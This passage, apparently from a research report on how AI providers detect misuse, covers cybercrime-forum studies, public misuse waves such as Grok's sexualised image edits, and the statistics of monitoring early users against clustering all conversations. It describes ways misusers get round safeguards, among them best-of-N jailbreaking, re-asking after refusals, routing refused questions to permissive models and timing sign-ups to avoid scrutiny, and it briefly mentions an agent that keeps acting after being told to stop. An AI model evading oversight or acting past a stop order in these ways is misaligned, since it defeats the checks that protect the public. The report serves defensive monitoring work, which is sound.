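Attackers may instead have had the same idea separately. Most of the 832 accounts already used Claude Code, and someone who asks an agent to write an attack program could easily think to ask it to run one. In a clear case of separate discovery from the September report, two Iranian units that shared no code or staff each used Claude to fix the same problems with a central system for tracking citizens. Neither needed to copy the other, because they had the same problem and the same tool. If attackers worked out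 the November method in this way, the time to watch is when a model becomes capable of something new, and almost anyone with a motive could be the first to try it.

The strongest direct evidence is for spread through public tools. Anthropic found that the activist and a Russian-speaking criminal group used freely available software that includes much of the method, and that several operations used such software or versions of it. Someone who downloads it doesn't need to know an earlier attacker or be able to invent the method. But public tools can't explain every case, because other groups built their own systems.

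The three explanations can also overlap, since a programmer might read about the campaign and publish a tool that copies it. But if the tool was public before November 2025, its makers did not get the idea from Anthropic's account.

Anthropic could test these explanations by listing from its own records when each account first used the method and with what software. If the accounts were copying the November report, there would be few cases before its publication and many after. If they had invented the method separately, their designs would vary, and some would be older than the report. If most accounts ran the same public software, investigators would do better to watch the sites where programmers publish such tools, and to try each new tool on Claude to learn what its traffic looks like.

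### What the early sighting made possible

About ten months passed between Anthropic's public account of the campaign and its report that the method had spread. Guru and colleagues write that by June 2026, seven months into that period, Anthropic had introduced automatic blocks on its most capable models for prohibited requests such as developing ransomware. It was also sending riskier security work through a programme that verifies who is asking. But it was still developing ways to detect attacks that an AI carries out in many steps by itself, which was the feature that had made the November campaign unusual.

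Meanwhile, the activist's campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. He tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. Defenders learned from the early sighting what to look for, and Anthropic gained time to protect its newest models, but this did not stop other attackers from using the method on older ones. The damage might have been worse without the early sighting, but there is no comparison to show how much.

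### Why the newest models hardly appear

Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved the Mythos class or Fable, the company's most capable public model, so misusers might seem to be late adopters of new models.

Part of the explanation is that people had less time to misuse Fable 5 than the older models, because Anthropic launched it during 2026. Anthropic also never opened Mythos to the public.

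Some misusers try new models early. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described how the Chinese company MiniMax was secretly using Claude's answers to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Another group, which had earlier stolen data from hotel-booking companies, tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed.

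A company that copies models always wants the best one, but other misusers may not need it. According to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude without using Fable, and the profiles talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

There is also direct evidence that safeguards drove misusers away from the newest models. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models for weeks because the stronger ones blocked such questions.

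A provider that looked only at successful misuse among Fable's first users would have missed both, even though they were active on its other models. It would do better to study the new model's refusals too, because a single refusal can lead investigators to a whole group of hidden users. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it more dangerous. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

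The platform sent questions through a service under which Anthropic kept no record of their content. Someone could misuse Fable through a service like this without ever appearing in a report. Anthropic banned the accounts it could find, but the operator returned within days and the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through similar services. The operator also changed the software to send the questions Claude would refuse to more permissive models.

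How much each explanation matters probably depends on the kind of misuse. Blocking is the best-supported explanation for cyberattacks and dangerous biology, which Fable's safeguards target. It is less convincing for romance scams, because the dating studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play service and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In such cases, it seems more likely that older models were good enough or that nobody noticed the misuse on newer ones.

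Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting that its newest models are hard to misuse. Its report does include embarrassing details, such as how a Chinese user got around a refusal by asking again and obtained a list of ten citizens for the police to control. Such details make the report more credible, but outsiders cannot count the cases Anthropic left out.

### How long misuse lasts before a company acts

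Judging how much warning a provider gets requires knowing when a misuse began and when the provider noticed it. Companies rarely publish both dates, but some of the cases they report allow a rough estimate.

OpenAI's 2026 reports mostly describe scams and influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups in China, one of which attacked American technology policy and tariffs. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank that praised Russia and filled its website largely with copied academic work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises a third OpenAI report, about a fake research centre in Latin America. The table lists these alongside an Anthropic case in which Russian freelancers wrote software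 for a swarm of attack drones.

| Operation | Earliest known date | Latest possible date of the ban | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone software (Anthropic) | Work began in mid-May 2026 | End of August 2026 | At most 3.5 months |
| Posts on technology and tariffs (OpenAI) | Linked accounts on X created in late 2025 | 10 June 2026 | About 5 to 8 months |
| Pro-Russian think tank (OpenAI) | Website registered in February 2025 | 25 August 2026 | 18 months |
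| Fake research centre (Bot Mutiny) | Fake email address in use in May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | About 5 months |

Only the first row gives a real limit on how long the misuse lasted, because Anthropic dates the start of the work itself. The figures in the other rows may be too high, because the operators may have started using ChatGPT long after the first date and OpenAI may have banned them well before it published. The figures could also be too low, since a group may have been active before the first sign that investigators found.

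Even so, a simple scam can spread far in several months. A misuse that doubled every two weeks would grow about 190-fold in three and a half months. Drone software is unlikely to spread that fast, because it takes skilled people months to build. But a provider that took three and a half months to find a new scam might find it only once it was common.

The drone freelancers opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, months before they started on the drones, and used eight of the nine only for ordinary work. If Anthropic had reviewed each account closely only for its first month, it would probably have found nothing. By contrast, the account used for a grant application to study relatives of the smallpox virus was newly opened. But it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its age didn't show how long any of them had been using AI.

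Investigators may also see only a small, routine part of an operation. The people behind the fake research centre used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior, and Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Yet OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-level scale of reach and impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. A provider that searched only for propaganda could have missed this operation.

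A user who is refused may carry out the plan by other means, and their later requests may reveal it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports also described many earlier operations, involving hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Leaving a known misuser active is hard to justify when the next request could do serious harm, but if OpenAI had banned this user at the first refusal, it might never have learned of these operations.

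### Learning from other companies' cases

A person who is new to one AI system may have misused another for years. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed that year was linked to a group OpenAI had caught in 2024. Anyone looking only at Anthropic's records would have thought the group was new to misusing AI.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. Anthropic credits its own investigations or detection systems with finding seven of them, and leads from outsiders with the other two. A research group that tracks Russian mercenaries provided a lead about a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI, which had noticed banned users returning to its service, provided a lead to someone who was mass-producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Users whom a rival has already banned could therefore make good sentinels, because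 they have shown a willingness to misuse AI and a provider has no such evidence about most new users. The companies would have to share enough information about them to recognise the same person under a new name.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of these records. Microsoft, for example, published its own findings in July 2026 on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to the Russian espionage group. News coverage provides less confirmation because stories such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mainly relay what Anthropic wrote.

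Nobody can confirm how many misusers the companies never caught, or how long those misusers' operations have lasted. Searching everyone in a defined group once would give a less distorted picture than selecting notable cases. Anthropic did something like this when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it repeated the search every month and examined a random sample of other accounts just as closely, it could measure whether a new misuse appears among those institutions first and how much later it appears among other users.

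## Evidence from outside the companies: cybercrime forums and public misuse waves

Criminals whom no AI company has caught may still talk about AI on the forums where they buy tools and swap methods. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied these conversations in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* to find out how far AI had changed cybercrime, and found plenty of interest but little disruption. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that one AI attack method had reached every class of attacker the company investigated.

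### What the researchers read

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages covering over 15 years. Its forums range from general hacking to video game cheating and romance scams. A search for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model" returned 808,526 threads. The researchers kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

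Two of them then analysed 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random from different forums and periods, and another 300 from topics that a computer program had identified. An AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about hacking with AI or "vibe coding" (having AI write programs from plain-language instructions). One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

About 80% of the threads the AI model picked were relevant, but on their own they would have been misleading. Most were long discussions of vibe coding, and the selection missed other uses of AI that were more common. The researchers concluded that such a tool largely finds what people already know to ask for. A provider that uses an AI model to search its records for new misuse could have the same problem, so its investigators should also read some records chosen at random.

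### Much interest, little disruption

Forum members were fascinated by "dark AI", meaning chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise as free of safeguards. Many asked for free access, but few described getting anything useful from them. The apparent makers of one of these chatbots admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and that anyone could get equally good results with a well-known jailbreak.

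AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program. Beginners often could not tell which part of the code was broken and found ready-made scripts from the forums more useful. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software vulnerability.

Criminals did adopt AI for spam, social media bots and some kinds of fraud. They filled websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising money, and used AI to produce messages, pictures and cloned voices for romance scams. People in these businesses already relied on automation, and many earned very little from each website or victim. Even with AI, they had to do a lot of work by hand.

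The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members took up Claude for coding in large numbers, as ordinary programmers were doing. Beginners still complained that they could not get good results, and many people who finished a project could not make money from it.

How much forum members discuss a tool or method is a poor guide to how much they use it. Talk of dark AI declined after early 2024, as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. Talk of automated article writing also declined from an early peak, but Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods worked and people had less to ask. Counting mentions alone would show a similar decline for both, although members had largely given up on dark AI and may have widely adopted automated article writing.

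### Why most criminal experiments stay small

To explain why some criminal ideas grow, Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage path from Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, which treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. The AI-written websites illustrate each stage:

1. **Preconditions** make the crime possible. Chatbots can write passable articles, and advertisers pay for visits to websites.
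2. **Barriers to entry** keep some people out. Someone who can't design a website needs a ready-made template.
3. **Pathways to scale** turn an experiment into a business. One forum member suggested having a chatbot turn a directory of local doctors into hundreds of pages.
4. **Bottlenecks** slow growth. People have to edit the articles by hand to keep search engines from marking them down.
5. **Weak defences** let the crime continue. These websites last only as long as Google fails to recognise them.
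6. **Saturation** limits growth. As more people publish such websites, each one earns less.

An idea can fail at any stage, and criminals have fewer resources than other entrepreneurs to rescue it. They can't raise money from investors, so they have to pay for experiments out of their profits, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers. Hughes and colleagues add that rivals may prey on them, the police may arrest them, and legitimate technology companies compete for people with the skills they need.

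A provider that raised an alarm at every early experiment would therefore raise mostly false alarms. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) found 27 AI products for criminals in forum conversations from the first seven months of 2025. Of these, 21 came up only once or twice, so most alarms about them would have concerned products that hardly anyone discussed. Experienced members dismissed even the best-known products, such as FraudGPT, as scams. But a few mentions don't prove that a product failed, because its maker may have sold it privately.

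The six stages suggest that asking what keeps a misuse rare is more useful than asking whether it is new. If spam still has to be edited by hand, a provider can treat it as a minor problem until a new model does the editing well enough, but a misuse that lacks only customers could grow at any time.

### Could forums give early warning?

Dupont and colleagues applied Rogers's adopter categories to 163 conversations on 21 forums. They concluded that expertise in criminal AI was still limited to a small core of innovators. They suggested that the authorities continuously monitor forums as an early warning system, looking for people who find new criminal uses for AI and for products likely to become popular.

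The "innovators" here are people who were early by mid-2025. Some may not be criminals, because police and security companies join these forums under false identities and have to post regularly to be believed.

The researchers also left out conversations about making pornography or sexual images of people without their consent, because these came mainly from less skilled forums and seemed peripheral to the study. Five months after the period they studied, people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of women on a huge scale. Hughes and colleagues, who used a wider range of forums, quote someone who was already selling AI-made nude images of "any girl" for a dollar each in the spring of 2023. A provider that watches only skilled criminals could miss misuse that takes little skill and harms far more people.

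*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) looked at which parts of a forum take up AI first, using about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from nine boards on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network. Only 0.3% mentioned AI, and 62% of those mentions were on the hacking board. The first mention of AI on a board about defrauding banks came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first on a board about money laundering came after 27 months.

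These delays rest on only three mentions on the banking board and five on the laundering board, so they are weak evidence that the hacking board could give the others more than a year's warning. If the banking board's three mentions fell at random over three years, there would be a one in eight chance that none came in the first 18 months. The chance that none of the laundering board's five came in the first 27 months is about one in a thousand, but all five were comments, and if they belonged to a single conversation, the chance would be one in four. A mention also doesn't show that anyone used AI, or that a particular misuse moved from one board to another.

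The study does identify a group that investigators could practically follow from one misuse to the next. Sundriyal and colleagues divided the boards into six steps of a fraud, from getting hacking tools to laundering the proceeds. Only 8.8% of accounts were active in three or more steps, but they wrote 48.4% of all posts and comments. Half of these accounts had been active for at least 206 days, while most others were active for less than a day. The study did not test whether these people took up AI earlier than others, so they may be useful sources of information about misuse without providing early warning of it.

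Researchers can also use forums to find misuse that no single provider can see. Among 61 conversations about legal AI tools, Dupont and colleagues found that 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude. Some forum members preferred models they could run on their own computers, because these had fewer restrictions and nobody could monitor them. Others warned that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police. Cautious criminals may therefore disappear from a provider's records because they fear surveillance, yet keep talking on forums, much as people who abused painkillers discussed online what they would have hidden from their doctors.

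### Why forums and companies give different pictures

The two sides disagree partly because they looked in different places. Anthropic's cases include state espionage groups, which have little reason to discuss their methods on an open forum. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and say they have limited insight into closed groups and larger operations. An attack method could spread among professionals without being discussed much on these forums.

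This may also explain why the two sides disagree about beginners. Anthropic found that the least skilled attackers it banned used Claude for almost as many techniques as the most skilled, but the forum researchers found that beginners got little out of AI. Anthropic would probably not have banned a beginner who gave up after an hour, but that beginner might complain on a forum. An attacker can also ask for help with many techniques without succeeding at any of them.

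Two of the datasets also end too early to show whether the method spread after Anthropic disclosed the campaign that introduced it. Dupont and colleagues' data end in July 2025, before the disclosure, and the main Cambridge data end on 10 December, within a month after it. Only the additional Cambridge data, which run to July 2026, cover much of the period in which Anthropic saw other attackers using the method.

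Even in those months, Hughes and colleagues found forum members using AI agents mostly for bots and dull administrative work, while Anthropic found criminals using agents to carry out attacks. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI made hacking much easier, people would be selling tools and guides for it on the forums. The lack of such sales is good evidence against a large change in ordinary cybercrime, because forum members have long sold each other anything that works.

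The forum evidence is weaker against the spread of a method that people can get for free. Hughes and colleagues report that when members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others usually told them to use the mainstream companies' own agents, so there was no need for a market in such bots and none developed. The attackers in several of Anthropic's cases likewise used freely available software. The spread that Anthropic reports could therefore be real even though there is little sign of it on the forums, but neither source shows how common the method is.

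Both sides also have reasons to be selective. Hughes and colleagues note that security companies gain from presenting small experiments as a major threat, and an AI company may want to show how capable its models are. On the forums, sellers exaggerate and successful criminals keep their best methods private. The Cambridge researchers are openly critical of AI hype and acknowledge that their results depend heavily on how they interpreted the posts.

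From late 2024, members of cybercrime forums complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. These complaints support Anthropic's evidence that safeguards drove some misusers away from its newest models, and they come from people with no interest in flattering the company.

### Three waves of misuse in public view

Some misuse becomes so common that anyone can see it. The table shows how much warning people outside the companies had in three such cases. The intervals are only a rough substitute for lead times.

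| | Face-swap pornography | Sora 2 videos of dead people | Sexualised images made with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known cases | Autumn 2017 | First days of October 2025 | By May 2025 |
| First prominent outside warning | 11 December 2017 | About 7 October 2025 | May 2025 |
| Mass use | Late January 2018 | Early October 2025 | Late December 2025 |
| Main company response | 7 February 2018 | 16 October 2025 | 14 January 2026 |
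| From warning to mass use | About 6 weeks | None | About 7 months |
| From warning to response | About 8 weeks | About 9 days | About 8 months |

All three cases became large, so they can't show how often early warnings are false. The many criminal AI products that failed are better evidence of that.

**Face-swap pornography.** In autumn 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces on the performers' bodies. He made them with freely available machine learning software. In an article for the technology site Motherboard on 11 December, the journalist Samantha Cole described his work and warned that others could do the same.

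Making such a video still took some technical skill. In January 2018 another Reddit user released FakeApp, a program that made it much easier, and the forum devoted to these videos grew to about 90,000 subscribers. Reddit banned the forum on 7 February.

Watching the first users would have worked fairly well here because they gathered in one public place and the man who started the trend was easy to find. But the software ran on people's own computers, so no provider could block it. Reddit could close the forum but not stop its members from making more videos elsewhere.

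OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025. It was invitation-only, but people downloaded it a million times in less than five days. OpenAI required consent for videos of living people but allowed historical figures, and users were soon making crude videos of dead celebrities. About a week after the launch, Zelda Williams publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. On 16 October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at the request of his estate.

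Limiting the app to invited users gave OpenAI little warning, because the invited group was already very large. The download figure measures how fast the app spread, not how much it was misused, but it shows that hundreds of thousands of people could have made such videos before the first prominent complaint. Inviting only a few thousand people in the first week might have revealed the same problem while it was still small. OpenAI could also have anticipated the problem, since its rules didn't protect dead people.

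People were making sexualised images with Grok long before the practice became notorious. An investigation in May 2025 found that the chatbot was answering requests such as "remove her clothes" and posting the results publicly, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*. Deepfake Watch reports that in August the Midas Project, an AI oversight group, told Grok's developer, xAI, that the chatbot was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited".

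In late December X added a button for editing images with Grok, which drew many complaints. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to use Grok to alter photographs of people. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

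The campaign group's estimate of three million images in 11 days averages about 190 a minute, while Reuters counted about ten requests a minute. The two figures can't be used to measure how fast the misuse grew, because Reuters counted one kind of public request over a few minutes and the estimate covers all sexualised images.

On 9 January, X limited image editing to paying subscribers, whom it could trace through their credit cards, according to Capture's *X (formally Twitter) allows in-app Grok AI image manipulation*. Five days later, X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

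Mass use therefore began about seven months after the first press reports and about four months after the Midas Project's warning. That would have been enough time to build a safeguard, since X introduced its block within about two weeks of the first Reuters count. The misuse was detected in time, but the companies failed to act on the warning.

### Did the Grok wave begin with people editing their own pictures?

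The Tom's Guide article *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-manipulated media, traced the trend to adult content creators who asked Grok for sexualised versions of their own photos as marketing. Almost immediately, other users began asking for similar images of women who had not agreed to it.

The December wave may have started this way, but these creators were not the first to use Grok like this. The requests reported in May came about seven months earlier, and "remove her clothes" suggests that the person asking was not the person in the picture. Copyleaks also based its account on Grok's public images, so it could not have seen images made in private.

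If Copyleaks is right about December, the first people in the wave harmed nobody, so a provider would have found no misuse among them, but they did show what the new button could do. The same request can be marketing when people upload their own photos and abuse when they upload someone else's, so a filter that reads only the words of the request can't tell the two apart.

In the face-swap and Grok cases, mass use followed soon after a new tool removed a barrier to entry. FakeApp let people who couldn't program swap faces, and the edit button gave everyone on X easy access to image editing. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about the seller who charged a dollar per nude image in 2023. People's willingness to pay suggests that safeguards had made such images hard for most people to produce, and the researchers propose tracking these prices to measure how well safeguards work.

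A provider could keep a list of misuses that are still rare and note what seems to be holding each one back. Before releasing a new feature, it could check whether the feature removes any of those obstacles. For Grok, the press reports from May would have been enough reason to add sexualised edits to the list. A button that offered image editing to everyone on X would then have been an obvious reason to test for them before launch.

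## Where AI users differ from shoppers, and what it does to detection

Much of the research on early adopters is about people who bought things, such as seed, snacks or internet calls. AI users differ from these shoppers in at least eight ways that affect how easily a provider can catch misuse. A few make this easier, but most weaken the case for watching a small group of early users.

### What the provider can see

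An AI provider can see how people use its system, whereas a shop that sells a kitchen knife can't see what the buyer does with it. This visibility makes misuse much easier to detect, but it helps sentinel schemes less than it helps the alternatives, because the provider can also run an automated check on every request.

Checking requests one at a time misses some misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. A reviewer who saw only one version might take it for an oddly worded question.

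Software agents that act for users leave more evidence but make it harder to interpret. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in 2026, are always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps their user connects (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). One instruction can therefore lead to many actions. When Anthropic measured use of its coding agent, Claude Code, it found that the agent split work into small requests, which Anthropic's system counted as separate tasks. An agent attacking a network would leave a similar trail of small steps, many of them harmless on their own.

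The provider also has to work out whether the user intended the harm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions the risk of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. That would be an AI failure, not misuse, but the two could look alike in the records.

### People who hide

Shoppers rarely hide their identity, but misusers do, and they open new accounts, which weakens any scheme that follows accounts over time. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the resellers opened another, so a new account could belong to an experienced misuser. OpenAI (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer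 who also used multiple ChatGPT accounts, on a smaller scale.

Opening thousands of accounts makes a misuser easier to find by random sampling. If a service has ten million accounts and the provider examines 10,000 of them at random, it can expect to find about 20 accounts from a misuser's network of 20,000. A person with one account has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The provider would still have to notice that the 20 accounts were connected.

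People also change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. If a provider announces that it closely examines the first 10,000 accounts after each launch, a misuser can wait and sign up later. Some may give up, which prevents harm but leaves the provider with less to detect. Others will move to a different system, which protects no one and means the provider can no longer observe them.

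Misusers may well move to an openly released model, where no provider is watching, so a sentinel scheme based on usage records can't work. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that investigators interview misusers, follow criminal forums, and look at leaked chat logs or what known criminals have bought. Misusers also combine several companies' models. In October 2025 OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not how they were used.

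### Harm, speed and change

Marketers care about early buyers mainly because of the people who will buy later. But one AI user can do serious harm even if nobody copies them, as the lone activist who broke into at least 14 organisations did. In such cases there may be no later wave for a sentinel to warn of. These users are also hard to identify beforehand, because Guru and colleagues found that skill is a weak predictor of how dangerous an attacker is.

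Adoption is also much faster. Iowa's farmers took 13 years to adopt hybrid corn, while a new AI misuse may spread in weeks, as in the earlier Bass model illustration. This shortens the warning a sentinel can give. The one advantage is that a provider could test its scheme on several misuses a year, whereas researchers who study farming may wait decades for results.

A snack is usually the same product a year after launch, but AI systems keep changing. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models for which the company requires extra safeguards, dates Claude Fable 5 to 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 to 31 August and Fable 5.2 to 9 November, gaps of about twelve and ten weeks. What a provider learns from one version's early users may therefore be out of date before the provider can act on it.

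But the provider knows when each change will happen and can plan to watch more closely then. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, data on Claude Code from a period that included a new model's release. Anthropic chose this period so that METR could compare use before and after the release. A provider could make the same comparison to see which kinds of misuse grow after a release.

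### How many users to watch

Suppose one user in 100,000 practises a certain misuse. If the provider watches *n* users chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one misuser is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

If the provider watches 10,000 users, the chance is 9.5%. To raise it to 95%, the provider has to watch about 300,000 users. If it can find a group in which the misuse is five times as common, about 60,000 are enough.

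The provider also has to recognise the misuser. Suppose it has a test that catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other people.

| | Random users | Users with fivefold enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 10,000 users include a misuser | 9.5% | 39% |
| Users needed for a 95% chance | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Misusers the test catches in that larger group, on average | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Other people it flags | 300 | 60 |

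About one alarm in 112 is genuine in the random group, compared with one in 23 in the enriched group. If a person needs half an hour to check each alarm, checking takes about 150 hours for the random group and about 30 for the enriched group.

The fivefold enrichment is an assumption, since none of the studies of early AI users measured it. Early users could even be a worse choice than random ones. If they practised the misuse one-fifth as often as everyone else, as in the example of the Burmese scam, the provider would have to watch about 1.5 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing it.

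### How much sooner the provider would know

An enriched group would also reach a given number of cases sooner than a random group of the same size. If the misuse doubles every seven days and enrichment is fivefold, the earlier formula, *d* × log₂*E*, gives a lead of 7 × log₂5, or about 16 days.

Scanning all users gains more time than fivefold enrichment does. Suppose the provider takes a misuse seriously once it has seen three cases. A scan of all users could find the first three, but a random 1% of users will include three, on average, only when there are 300 in total. Going from three cases to 300 takes log₂100, or about 6.6, doublings. If each doubling takes seven days, scanning everyone instead of a random 1% gains about 46 days, 30 more than fivefold enrichment does. If the misuse doubles every two days, the full scan gains about 13 days and the enriched group less than five.

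Even a perfect sentinel group could only match the full scan. A group containing 1% of users can't have an enrichment above 100, because at 100 it already contains every misuser.

All this assumes that the automated scan can recognise the misuse. If investigators read the records of 1% of users, among whom misuse is five times as common as among users overall, and recognise every case, they will find 5% of all cases. An automated scan of everyone will find more only if it recognises more than 5% of cases. It should easily do that for a familiar scam, but it may miss every case of a misuse that nobody has described.

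Sentinels therefore still have two good uses. When a provider has more alarms than its staff can check, they can start with the groups in which alarms are most often genuine. Investigators can also read some early users' records without a particular misuse in mind, to find kinds that no classifier yet detects. They can then build a classifier for what they find and run it on all users.

However, reading 60,000 accounts at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Most providers would have to read a smaller group of accounts and accept a lower chance of success, or have an AI model summarise the records first.

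### Clustering everyone's conversations

If AI models are summarising records anyway, they can do it for far more people than a sentinel group. This is the main alternative to watching early users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does it with a system of that name, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in four steps:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
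2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. The system arranges the clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse them on a kind of map.

Analysts can therefore notice a strange cluster without knowing to look for it. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

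Clio found misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play.

Anthropic also used Clio in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude did this, and used the results to improve its safeguards and act against some accounts. In effect, it was watching early uses of the feature rather than early users, so people could appear in the sample regardless of when they had joined. This avoids the problem of sign-up dates, though one launch can't show how much warning the method usually gives.

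Clustering is poor at finding rare misuse. Tamkin and colleagues say that it can't be relied on to find a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a particular misuse, and 50 of them are needed to form a noticeable cluster. The provider would then have to process five million conversations. That would cost only about $2,400, but if the misuse were catastrophic, 50 conversations would be far too many to wait for.

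The results also depend on what analysts ask the system to summarise. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations themselves. Some clusters revealed breaches of Anthropic's rules, and the company passed these clusters to its safeguards team. It also published most of them, but altered or removed those that described ways round its safeguards. The groups received no data from business customers or developers using the API, so their results can't show how those people misuse Claude.

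### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Some businesses use zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't keep their requests after answering them. The provider can check each request as it arrives, but can't look back for a pattern. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept requests to its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, with temporary exemptions for some customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a replacement for these exemptions entered public testing in November. The replacement looks for misuse across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage.

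In August 2026 OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Software compares a customer's related requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem. OpenAI's staff can't see what the customer wrote unless the customer chooses to share it.

These systems let a provider find patterns among customers whose records it could not previously search. They are less suited to discovering a new kind of misuse, because an investigator who receives only a category and a severity can't notice something that fits no category. A 30-day limit on keeping records also means that if a provider first recognises a misuse two months after it began, the records showing who started it may be gone.

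### Objections to singling out early users

Almost everyone in a watched group is innocent. In the example with fivefold enrichment, about 59,997 of the 60,000 people have nothing to do with the misuse, and signing up early is no evidence against them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and business plans, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that closer monitoring may infringe users' privacy and go against their expectations.

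Even if a provider already holds these records and scans them automatically, many people would probably mind a stranger reading their conversations more than a program scanning them. Anthropic tells business customers of its most capable models that, by default, its staff can't read the conversations it keeps. Human review has to go through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged something. Only a few approved reviewers can do it, and a log they can't alter records each review. Reading people's conversations just because they signed up early would be hard to reconcile with such a policy. It would be easier to justify having reviewers start with cluster summaries and open an account only when a summary gave them a reason.

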